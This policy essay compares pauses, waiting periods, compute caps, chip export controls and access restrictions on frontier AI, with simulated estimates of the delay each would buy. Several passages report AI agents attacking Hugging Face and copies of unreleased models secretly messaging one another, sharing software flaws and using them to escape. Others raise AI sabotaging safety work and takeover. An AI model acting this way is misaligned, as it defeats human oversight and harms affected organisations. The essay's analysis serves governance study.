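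A restriction could still slow development by reducing revenue. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, speculated that some people who worry about existential risk might welcome the June order because it could slow AI development. Kahn pointed out that it might also discourage investors, who had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown and returned less than three weeks later, and Anthropic could sell its other models throughout. METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which does not suggest a lasting slowdown. An order that covered every company's best models for a year would reduce revenue much more, though companies might then use the idle chips for research.

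Restricting access might also slow rivals that copy models. There is good evidence that copying happens. American developers have detected distillation from China on their platforms, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described it in a memo as taking place on an "industrial scale", according to ASIS International. The evidence that restrictions prevent copying is much weaker. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, yet Zhipu built a model with similar hacking abilities within five months. Zhipu's engineers might have learned from other American models, or used very little distillation. Even if restrictions did slow these rivals, safety researchers would gain time only if the leading companies also slowed down in response.

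Access rules can also move people and chips away from work on the next model. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved enough staff to double the number working on its safeguards. After the order, it promised the government dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and joint research on AI security. This shift in resources is probably the most useful indirect effect for safety, although Anthropic gave no total for either the staff or the compute. Much of this work aims to stop users from misusing a model, and a classifier that blocks a hacker's request does not help researchers find out whether the model would deceive its own developers.

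Some people who study that question work outside the companies, and a list of trusted partners can exclude them too. Anthropic brought back Mythos 5 on 26 June for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and few university alignment labs would fit that description.

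## Limiting who may build a frontier model

Zhipu needed engineers, a training method and a lot of chips to build GLM-5.3, but it did not need a place on Anthropic's list of trusted partners. A government that wants to keep such models rare has to withhold at least one of those three inputs, and chips are the easiest to withhold.

One reason to limit who may build a frontier model is that a few developers are easier to supervise than many. The AI Futures Project's example of a 1 percent monthly risk per company shows how much the number of developers could matter. Over 18 months, the combined risk would be 66 percent with six companies, 42 percent with three and 17 percent with one. But this assumes that the last company is no more reckless than the others, and it leaves out the danger of one company alone controlling the most powerful AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial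 Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute.

Supporters also argue that a leader with nobody close behind can afford to be careful. But nothing makes it do so.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known limit on who may hold a technology. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and its other members promise not to acquire the weapons. In return, those members get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Even so, the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

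Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece, replies that the treaty didn't work. It argues that four more countries have acquired the bomb since, and that most American allies held back because they expected the United States to defend them, regardless of the treaty. The point about allies is good. The count of four is less damaging than it sounds, because in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

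The comparison with enriched uranium fits chips quite well, because they are also physical objects that a seller can count and withhold, and few companies can make them. A data centre big enough for frontier training is also hard to hide because it uses so much power.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits finished models badly, because people can download a model but not a warhead. The *Free Beacon* notes that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. A bomb also needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Inspectors can tell power-station fuel from bomb material by its level of enrichment, but they have no similar test to tell a model that repairs a hospital's software from one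 that attacks it.

An AI treaty would presumably offer countries access to others' frontier models if they agree not to build their own. But the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly the US government can cut off access, so other governments might reasonably prefer to have their own models.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest if the main worry is losing control of AI. A warhead doesn't act by itself, so keeping new owners from getting one removes much of the danger. But limiting who may build frontier models probably wouldn't have stopped the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they came from OpenAI, which almost anyone would include among the permitted builders.

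China is one of the five nuclear-armed states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Mallaby wants to negotiate with it over AI. But the United States, through its chip controls, treats China as the main country to keep out.

### Chip export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and this year it has both loosened and tightened the rules. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, loosened them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, while stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders, and it can ship at most half as many of a given chip to China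 as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of US-licensed AI chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's interim chief executive gave no reason. Several large Chinese internet companies had recently obtained about 10,000 H200 chips each. Roughly 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because China's government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports.

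At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 10,000 H200s would take about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. The chips in Hong Kong would take about five days if someone could run them as one cluster. So for now, the Chinese government may be holding back its own developers as much as the American government is.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling them remote access to American chips.

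BIS tightened this in a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into certain data centres. These centres provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, which would need about ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese start-up could rent enough computing for experiments, but far less than a frontier training run needs.

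The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement, so a qualifying American cloud company can keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia.

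Congress may further restrict chip sales to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December, contains three measures on China's access to AI chips. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders agreed to include a bill that would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

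These controls mainly exclude Chinese companies, wherever they operate. American companies can buy as many chips as they can afford, and Chinese companies can still use Chinese-made chips and any American ones they already have.

### Licences, cloud checks and protected weights

Under a licensing system, a government decides which developers may train models above some threshold. The United States doesn't have such a system, though the charters in the Sanders and Casar bill would come close to one. A licensing requirement stops domestic companies that can't get a licence from training these models, but it doesn't bind foreign developers. Licensed companies can develop models as fast as the terms of their licences allow.

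A licensing requirement might exclude few companies from the frontier, because the cost of training already excludes most of them. Scharre (2024) wrote in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that rising costs were pushing frontier research towards an oligopoly and had already priced out academics and start-ups. Licensing would matter more a few years later, when hundreds of companies could afford to train a model that only three or four can afford today. The established companies might then favour licensing for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping out competitors.

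Identity checks by cloud providers are meant to cover developers who rent chips. Under BIS's January rule, an exporter that wants to send H200s to China must list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and several other places, and the buyer must screen its customers. Under the November rule, data centres are expected to find out who owns or controls their customers. These checks exclude sanctioned buyers and poorly disguised shell companies. They don't show what a customer is training, so a respectable start-up with a reckless project would pass. They also don't cover companies that use their own data centres.

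Anyone who steals a finished model avoids every restriction on training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it would take to train one. Good security keeps the model from foreign spies and dishonest employees, but it doesn't stop the owner from continuing development. Developers are likely to accept security more readily than the other measures here, because they already have reasons to protect an expensive product.

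The United States also nearly imposed an export control on weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. That May, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights.

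Although a thief would not have applied for a licence, the requirement would have given officials a say in which foreign data centres could hold a copy of a model, and every extra copy must be guarded. Scharre had recommended combining controls on compute with export controls on certain trained models. The government has dropped the model controls but kept those on compute.

### The same chip limit as a restriction or a pause

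The 2025 framework would also have limited how many chips foreign companies could buy. Companies from most countries could have applied to install the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS set these allocations one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. American companies could still have built clusters of any size in the United States.

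If BIS had enforced these allocations and applied them to American companies, and China had accepted them too, nobody could have bought enough chips to train a model at the expected frontier. The same limits would then have capped AI development and come close to pausing larger training runs. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development between countries and changing its overall pace as separate uses of compute policy.

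Export controls on China are easy to confuse with a cap on frontier development because both leave some companies with fewer chips. But when chips are scarce, one that Nvidia doesn't sell to a Chinese company can go to an American one, and the conditions in the January rule are partly meant to ensure that American customers come first. Controls on China can therefore speed up frontier development. A cap has to limit the leading developers too, so inspectors would need to count American chips along with everyone else's.

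### Why exclusion wears off

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall 169-fold in two years, so a job that costs $1 million today would then cost about $5,900.

This is the cost of running a model, not training one. It shows how soon more people will be able to afford a capability that somebody already sells or gives away, but not how soon they could build it themselves. Scharre estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a model to a given capability was falling about 1,000-fold every five years, or roughly fourfold a year. The table assumes that both trends continue.

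| Years from now | Running a job that costs $1 million today | Training a model that costs $100 million today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77,000 | $25 million |
| 2 | $5,900 | $6.3 million |
| 3 | $460 | $1.6 million |

Developers without access to better chips would not get the full benefit of either trend, but they would still gain from better algorithms. Scharre calculated that maximally effective export controls could make training about ten times as expensive for them by 2027. Algorithms were then doubling in efficiency every eight or nine months, fast enough to offset a tenfold cost increase in 27 to 30 months. That fits his conclusion that restricted developers would reach each level of capability two to three years after frontier developers.

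By then the frontier would have moved on, and Scharre expected the relative gap to keep growing. So chip controls can keep a country behind for a long time without permanently denying it any particular capability. That is enough for a government that only wants to stay ahead, but someone who fears what happens once many developers can build AI that escapes human control gains only a delay of two or three years.

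The delay may be shorter in practice. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This comparison covers only one capability, and the controls had large gaps, since Chinese companies could get H200s and rent better chips abroad.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may also have helped. Ten million answers at one cent each would cost $100,000, a tiny part of the cost of a frontier model. The copy is usually worse than the original, but its developer skips many of the experiments needed to build the original. Whenever the leader releases a better model, its followers get better answers to train on, so going faster doesn't increase the lead as much as the leader might expect.

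The leading developer could keep its best model for internal use, but it would lose sales, and outsiders would know less about what the model can do. Theft could still give a rival the model's capabilities.

### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

Suppose chip controls put Chinese developers twelve months behind American companies instead of six. If the American companies continue at full speed, the first dangerous model still arrives on the same date. The second may arrive later, which has some value, but safety researchers get no more time to prepare for the first. They get that time only if the leader slows down or moves people and chips into safety work.

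Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently slowed development voluntarily, but only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks and moved technical staff into safety and security, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. Their record before that is worse. OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings for months, and Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with a stronger model in about two months.

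Even a careful American company would struggle to use the US lead over China, because its closest competitor is usually another American company a few months behind. If Anthropic spent six months of that lead on safety research, it would probably fall behind OpenAI long before Zhipu caught up. American companies would have to slow down together to use more than a few weeks of the lead, and that would probably require a law.

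Chip policy has a different purpose. BIS's January rule refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and a government with that goal has little reason to give up any of its lead for safety research. Even if the government gives up none of its lead, the lead may not last. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute encourage the countries they target to develop separate supply chains, and China's limits on H200 imports suggest this is already happening.

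## The case against both slowing and restricting

Critics who oppose every kind of rule described so far include investors in AI start-ups, supporters of open-source software and people who distrust regulators. Many of them accept that AI is dangerous, but they think the drawbacks of slowing or restricting it would outweigh the benefits, or that doing so would create new dangers.

### What a year of delay costs

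About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, delaying it by a year would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. About 20 million people would die during even the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day waiting period. In their review of pacing for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan add "abundant robotic labor" to the benefits that might arrive late.

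Supporters of slowing can answer with similar arithmetic. In a world of eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay that lowered the risk by one point would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused, even if superintelligence would otherwise have ended all death immediately.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, puts the average person's chance of dying at 0.75 percent a year and the chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. Depending on which figure one uses, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

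The philosopher Nick Bostrom would accept less delay. As Carlsmith describes his argument, which counts only people alive today, a slowdown of a few years is about the most that could be worthwhile, even if the risk starts at 99 percent. The value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls, and once researchers have finished the easy safety work, another year may not lower it enough to make up for that year's deaths. Bostrom also uses a higher death rate, 2.5 percent a year, because he assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high.

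The table shows the longest delay that could be worthwhile, given these figures, if waiting removed all the risk from AI. No delay is likely to do that, so the real limits are shorter.

| Risk from AI without a delay | People alive today, Carlsmith's death rate | People alive today, Bostrom's death rate | Humanity's survival, 0.1% a year from other threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 months | 5 months | 10 years |
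| 5% | 7 years | 2 years | 51 years |
| 10% | 14 years | 4 years | 105 years |
| 20% | 30 years | 9 years | 223 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and cares mainly about people alive today therefore has good reason to oppose a long pause. Carlsmith criticises supporters who talk as if a pause would be worthwhile at that level of risk however slowly safety research progressed. The acceptable delays in the last column are much longer because it counts future generations, who lose little if superintelligence arrives ten years late but lose everything if humanity dies out. Carlsmith calls ignoring them a "morally glaring omission". That is a strong reply, but people who are ill now would have to wait for the sake of people who don't exist yet, and many of those who are ill may refuse.

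These figures also assume that the world gets no more dangerous during the delay. If existing models make it easier to engineer a pandemic and defences don't keep up, each year of waiting is more dangerous. This is Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long slowdown. It is also a good argument against waiting for near certainty, such as the "broad scientific consensus" demanded in the 2025 superintelligence statement, because the last few years of waiting might add very little safety.

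How much people lose depends on the rule. Under most of the pauses proposed so far, hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, and would probably need years to get the full benefit of them. Fist and Khan's plan to move resources into applied tools, such as the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, might even spread the benefits more widely. An access restriction can take away a model that people already rely on, as the June order did to Fable 5's customers for almost three weeks.

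### Finding problems by building

Engineers often discover how a system fails only when they run it. In 2023 Belrose objected that a halt would leave safety researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study, and this year's incidents support her objection. Fist and Khan describe how copies of OpenAI's unreleased models found ways to contact one another during training and internal testing, and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. The copies then shared flaws they had found in software libraries and used them to escape. Researchers who had only older models, or who tested one copy at a time, would probably have missed this behavior.

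Ordinary use exposes problems too. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards only after Amazon's researchers got around them. People could still find such faults during a pause on training, because they would still have the existing models. But an access restriction leaves fewer outsiders to look for them.

But people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. OpenAI's agents did little damage, but Scher and colleagues fear that a later failure would be irreversible. Learning by building doesn't require building at full speed. If each generation of models fails in a new way, researchers need time to fix one failure before they create the next. The argument that researchers must build to learn is also weaker if today's models already show the problems that matter, as Amodei believes.

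Carlsmith accepts much of the objection. He thinks proposals to shut down nearly all AI development can miss the hardest part of the problem, which is how to continue the safety research that the halt is meant to make time for. He thinks restraint should mainly allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research that AI does itself. He would reapply the rules at each new level of capability and let developers take the next step once they have met the safety standard.

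Some supporters of a total halt would rather give up this research because they fear it would also produce more capable models. Their only good answer to Belrose's objection is that continuing development would be even more dangerous.

### Who gains power from the rules

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, warned that centralising AI in the name of safety would reserve the most powerful technology for groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. "These groups could become more powerful than any state", it argued. It preferred open-source development, in which many people share and improve the same models. That would spread power more widely, but attackers could also use the models, and nobody could withdraw them once they were released.

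The essay's warning applies most directly to access and build restrictions, because somebody has to choose who may use or build the models. Howard Lutnick made such a choice in June when he decided which institutions could use Mythos 5. An official with that power can reward political friends or obedient companies. Licences to build frontier models would create the same temptation, and existing licence holders would have a strong interest in keeping licences scarce.

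A rule that binds every developer equally doesn't need a list of favoured companies. Carlsmith isn't very worried about most domestic regulation, for the related reason that a regulator can say "stop" or "go" without controlling any AI itself. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them, and it doesn't limit the country to one aircraft maker. AI companies could likewise submit their safety cases to one agency while keeping their methods secret from one another and continuing to compete.

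A rule that is the same for every company can still help some more than others. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics fear a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. That risk depends on where the rule starts to apply. If Congress stopped all new training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, companies that already had models ten times that size could keep selling them, unless another rule stopped them, while a start-up just below the limit would have no legal way to match those models. Amodei's proposed law would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and leave followers free to catch up.

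Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. If preparing a safety case costs $50 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million would spend half. The AI Futures Project's minimum share of compute for customers would also be hardest on a newcomer that reached the frontier before it had many customers.

Leaving AI unregulated can also concentrate power. Fist and Khan note that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay could put a company much further ahead of everyone else, perhaps far enough to dominate in cyber operations or mass persuasion. They cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala, as an example of what a very powerful company can do. A waiting period would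 narrow the gap between an AI company and everyone else.

Carlsmith worries much more about international restraint. China is unlikely to trust an American regulator, and the United States would fear that Chinese staff at an international agency would pass on secrets from American safety cases. Countries might then merge their AI projects, or one country might use overwhelming military power to enforce the rules on the rest. Scher and colleagues' plan for a halt has this weakness because it would end with a single monitored project. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless governments renew them. These might help, but a government that already dominated AI could ignore the expiry date.

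### Are the companies making a strategic retreat?

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September and his main rivals agreed, some observers suspected a commercial motive. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an EconoTimes article first published by The Conversation, asks whether the companies were making a "strategic retreat". It suggests that a voluntary slowdown might put off stricter laws such as the Sanders and Casar bill, and could give the leading companies time to recover the enormous cost of their existing models. It adds that expensive safety standards and chip export limits could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors, and that safety would be a convenient excuse if progress was about to stall anyway.

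The last of these now looks unlikely, at least for Anthropic, given METR's evidence that its models are improving faster than before. The idea that companies want to avoid strict laws also fits Amodei less well now that he has proposed letting the government block models and keeping companies liable for harm. But the suspicion about chip limits is reasonable, because the limits would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors without slowing Anthropic.

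Karpf thinks Amodei's fears are genuine but notes that everything Amodei proposed in September would benefit Anthropic. He is especially sceptical of the outside evaluators who would work inside each company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth as much for similar work, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from people who had also invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

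This is a good argument against letting companies choose and pay their own inspectors, but not against slowing them down. A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, as seat-belt manufacturers do when cars are required to have seat belts. A company's support for a rule should therefore count for little, whether for or against it. Lawmakers should be most suspicious when a rule slows everyone except the company that proposed it.

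### What opponents would do instead

President Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. The best precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the risks of new DNA technologies. EconoTimes says the conference did much to keep research from outpacing people's understanding of the dangers, but that AI companies may find restraint harder because commercial rivals rarely hold back. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Even Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them", TechRadar reports.

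Others want the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. The venture capital firm a16z objects to state laws that require paperwork about how developers build models, because the cost makes it harder for start-ups to keep pace with larger companies. The firm invests in start-ups, so it would benefit from lighter rules, but small companies do have fewer lawyers to handle the paperwork. Chilson (2025) went further, urging policymakers in testimony to a House committee to remove old regulatory barriers and resist adding new ones. He expects AI to help small teams compete with larger companies.

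Rules about use work best when there is a user to punish and the harm is small enough that punishing them afterwards is acceptable. They work well against a company that uses a chatbot to defraud its customers. They do little to stop someone who wants to start a pandemic, who would already be breaking laws against mass murder, and nothing to stop AI agents that hack another company without anyone asking them to.

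*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, by Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, was published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Amir rejects a limited pause that the few frontier developers could verify, because rival states don't trust each other enough to stop. He would focus instead on the most dangerous uses, by requiring a human to authorise any lethal force and setting up direct lines of communication between major powers for crises. He argues that each country benefits from these measures whatever its rivals do. This is convincing for the communication lines but less so for the rule on lethal force, because a general whose enemy can strike in seconds may see human approval as a dangerous delay.

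Opponents of slowing also want stronger defences in society, as do many of its supporters. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would have few downsides even if the worst risks never appeared. They recommend investing in technology that helps society withstand and recover from disruption, and they want Congress to require more openness about risk. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally.

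Defences are much weaker against engineered viruses than against hacking, because protection takes longer to develop and distribute. Fist and Khan report that current AI models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. Faster AI progress would leave defenders even less time.

Opposing every restriction can conflict with building defences, even in cybersecurity. The Washington Free Beacon wants Americans to stay ahead in "identifying and fixing vulnerabilities". Project Glasswing helped defenders do that, but only because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from almost everyone else.

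## How much time each measure would buy

Many supporters of pauses, waiting periods and compute caps want more time for safety research. They disagree first about how much time each measure would provide, and when. Delaying a training run by six weeks doesn't necessarily delay dangerous AI by six weeks, and an extra month now may be less useful than an extra month later.

### Calendar delay and useful delay

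Calendar delay is the number of days by which a rule postpones a dangerous capability. Useful delay also depends on what researchers can do with those days. Suppose a hundred safety researchers get six extra months. If AI models double their output, they can do work that would otherwise take a hundred person-years. If the six months come later, when models multiply their output by ten, they can do five hundred person-years' worth and test their ideas on models much closer to the dangerous ones.

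The later months are also riskier. A company that spends six months with a model almost capable of automating AI research has to protect it from theft throughout, and the model might sabotage the safety work. Late delay is therefore worth more only if researchers use it well. American companies that use up part of their lead over China on an early delay may also not have that time later.

### The AI Futures Model

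Most of the published estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation built by the AI Futures Project. Its main inputs are a company's compute and the work done by its human researchers and AI models. From these it calculates how fast the company's AI improves. Better AI then does more of the research, which speeds up the next round of improvement. The simulation has three main milestones:

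1. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, so it can automate AI research completely.
3. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the leading human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work.

The group originally predicted the first milestone by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. But nobody knows what length of task would show that a model can replace every programmer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, by estimating how quickly the extra speed doubles. If engineers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, and the extra speed doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast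 in six months and five times as fast in a year.

After the first milestone, progress depends mostly on compute for experiments and on the AI's skill at choosing which ones to run. AI gets better at finding good ideas as they become harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

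These results are very uncertain projections. According to the *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), only some of the parameters come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one parameter could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasts have also moved a lot in the past year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR published its November assessment of Anthropic, which the group took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of the simulation.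 In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

The estimates of delay should be somewhat more reliable than the dates, because each one compares two runs of the same simulation, one with the rule and one without. An error that makes both runs a year too early largely cancels out, but an error about how much AI speeds up research does not, and the size of that effect is disputed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 percent, because the company would also have given its faster researchers more chips. If he is right, taking away researchers' newest model would slow them less than in the simulation, and taking away their chips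 would slow them more.

### Waiting periods and a late training run

The table shows the group's median projections.

| Measure | What it delays | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
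| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock used the same simulation to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

Each wait would delay AI that can automate research by roughly the length of the wait, and AI that beats top experts by nearly twice that. The longer wait would add between one and a half and three months to the period between those milestones. Those extra months are probably the most useful part of the delay, because researchers would have an AI as good as the best of them.

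Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks would gain only an estimated two or three days because other research continues. One estimate, for a single company in a single year, put final training runs at only about a tenth of research compute. The delayed run also benefits from six more weeks of research. If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, roughly the current rate according to one of the group's models, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 30 percent more out of each operation. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model. Lifland thinks two or three days is a slight underestimate, but even a week would be a small gain from a six-week delay.

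Gould and Bostock's two results also allow a rough estimate of the delay from the AI Futures Project's nine-month limit on the age of models used in research. The 14-day wait produced about 2.6 days of delay for each day of waiting, and the 60-day wait about 2.1. If that ratio keeps falling at the same rate, nine months would delay superintelligence by about 15 months. If it stays at 2.1, the delay would be about 19 months. These estimates go far beyond the two data points they are based on, but they suggest that a nine-month limit could provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants, while his own 60 to 90 days would not.

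### Taking compute away from research

A cap on research compute can buy more time than a short waiting period, and it starts slowing progress immediately. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post based on a modified version of the AI Futures Model, estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would progress about six times more slowly. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

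A tenfold cut in compute slows progress less than tenfold because researchers with fewer chips can still think, and they can choose their experiments more carefully. But the slowdown is greater than the loss of experiments alone would cause, because a company with less compute needs better software to reach the same capability. It therefore has to find more new ideas, and each is harder to find than the last. Under the post's assumptions, cutting compute by a factor of *c* slows progress by a factor of *c* raised to the power (*e* + *d*)/(1 + *d*), where *e* is how strongly research depends on compute and *d* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. When *d* is very large, a tenfold cut slows progress nearly tenfold.

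Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company now spends 64 percent of its compute on this research, so the cap would cut that share by a factor of a little over four. By the formula above, progress would be about three times slower, so six months of progress would take about eighteen months. That is a delay of about a year, which fits their estimate. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

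The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter limit. Once AI can fully automate coding, a company could use only 5 percent of its compute for capabilities research, with 25 percent for published safety research and the rest for customers. The group assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, so the effect would be the same as spending 10 percent on capabilities research. For the company in Larsen and Dean's example, that is a more than sixfold cut, which would make progress about four times slower. In the group's risk example, the 18 months from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would become about six years. This rough calculation assumes the company's total compute stays fixed. The delay would be shorter if its compute kept growing.

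Measuring only calendar delay can also miss much of the benefit of moving compute. In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research delays nothing, but it reduces the risk almost as much as the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research. The difference is less than one percentage point.

### Compute caps or deployment lags?

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a LessWrong post by Lifland and Dean, compares the two approaches. A deployment lag is a waiting period measured in months. The post also covers a freeze, which bans the use in AI research of any model above a fixed capability level.

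The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued for blocking internal use instead of reallocating compute. Lifland and Dean consider caps as good as blocking internal use or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag on internal use has more effect later. They see little difference between the two, so they would support whichever was much easier to get.

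Another reason to combine the two rules is that they fail under different conditions. If Tadepalli is right that chips explain most of the recent acceleration, the cap would cause most of the slowdown, but the lag would if AI labour soon matters much more. A cap on its own also weakens as companies buy more chips. A company that doubled its total compute every year would return to its old level of research compute about two years after a fourfold cut.

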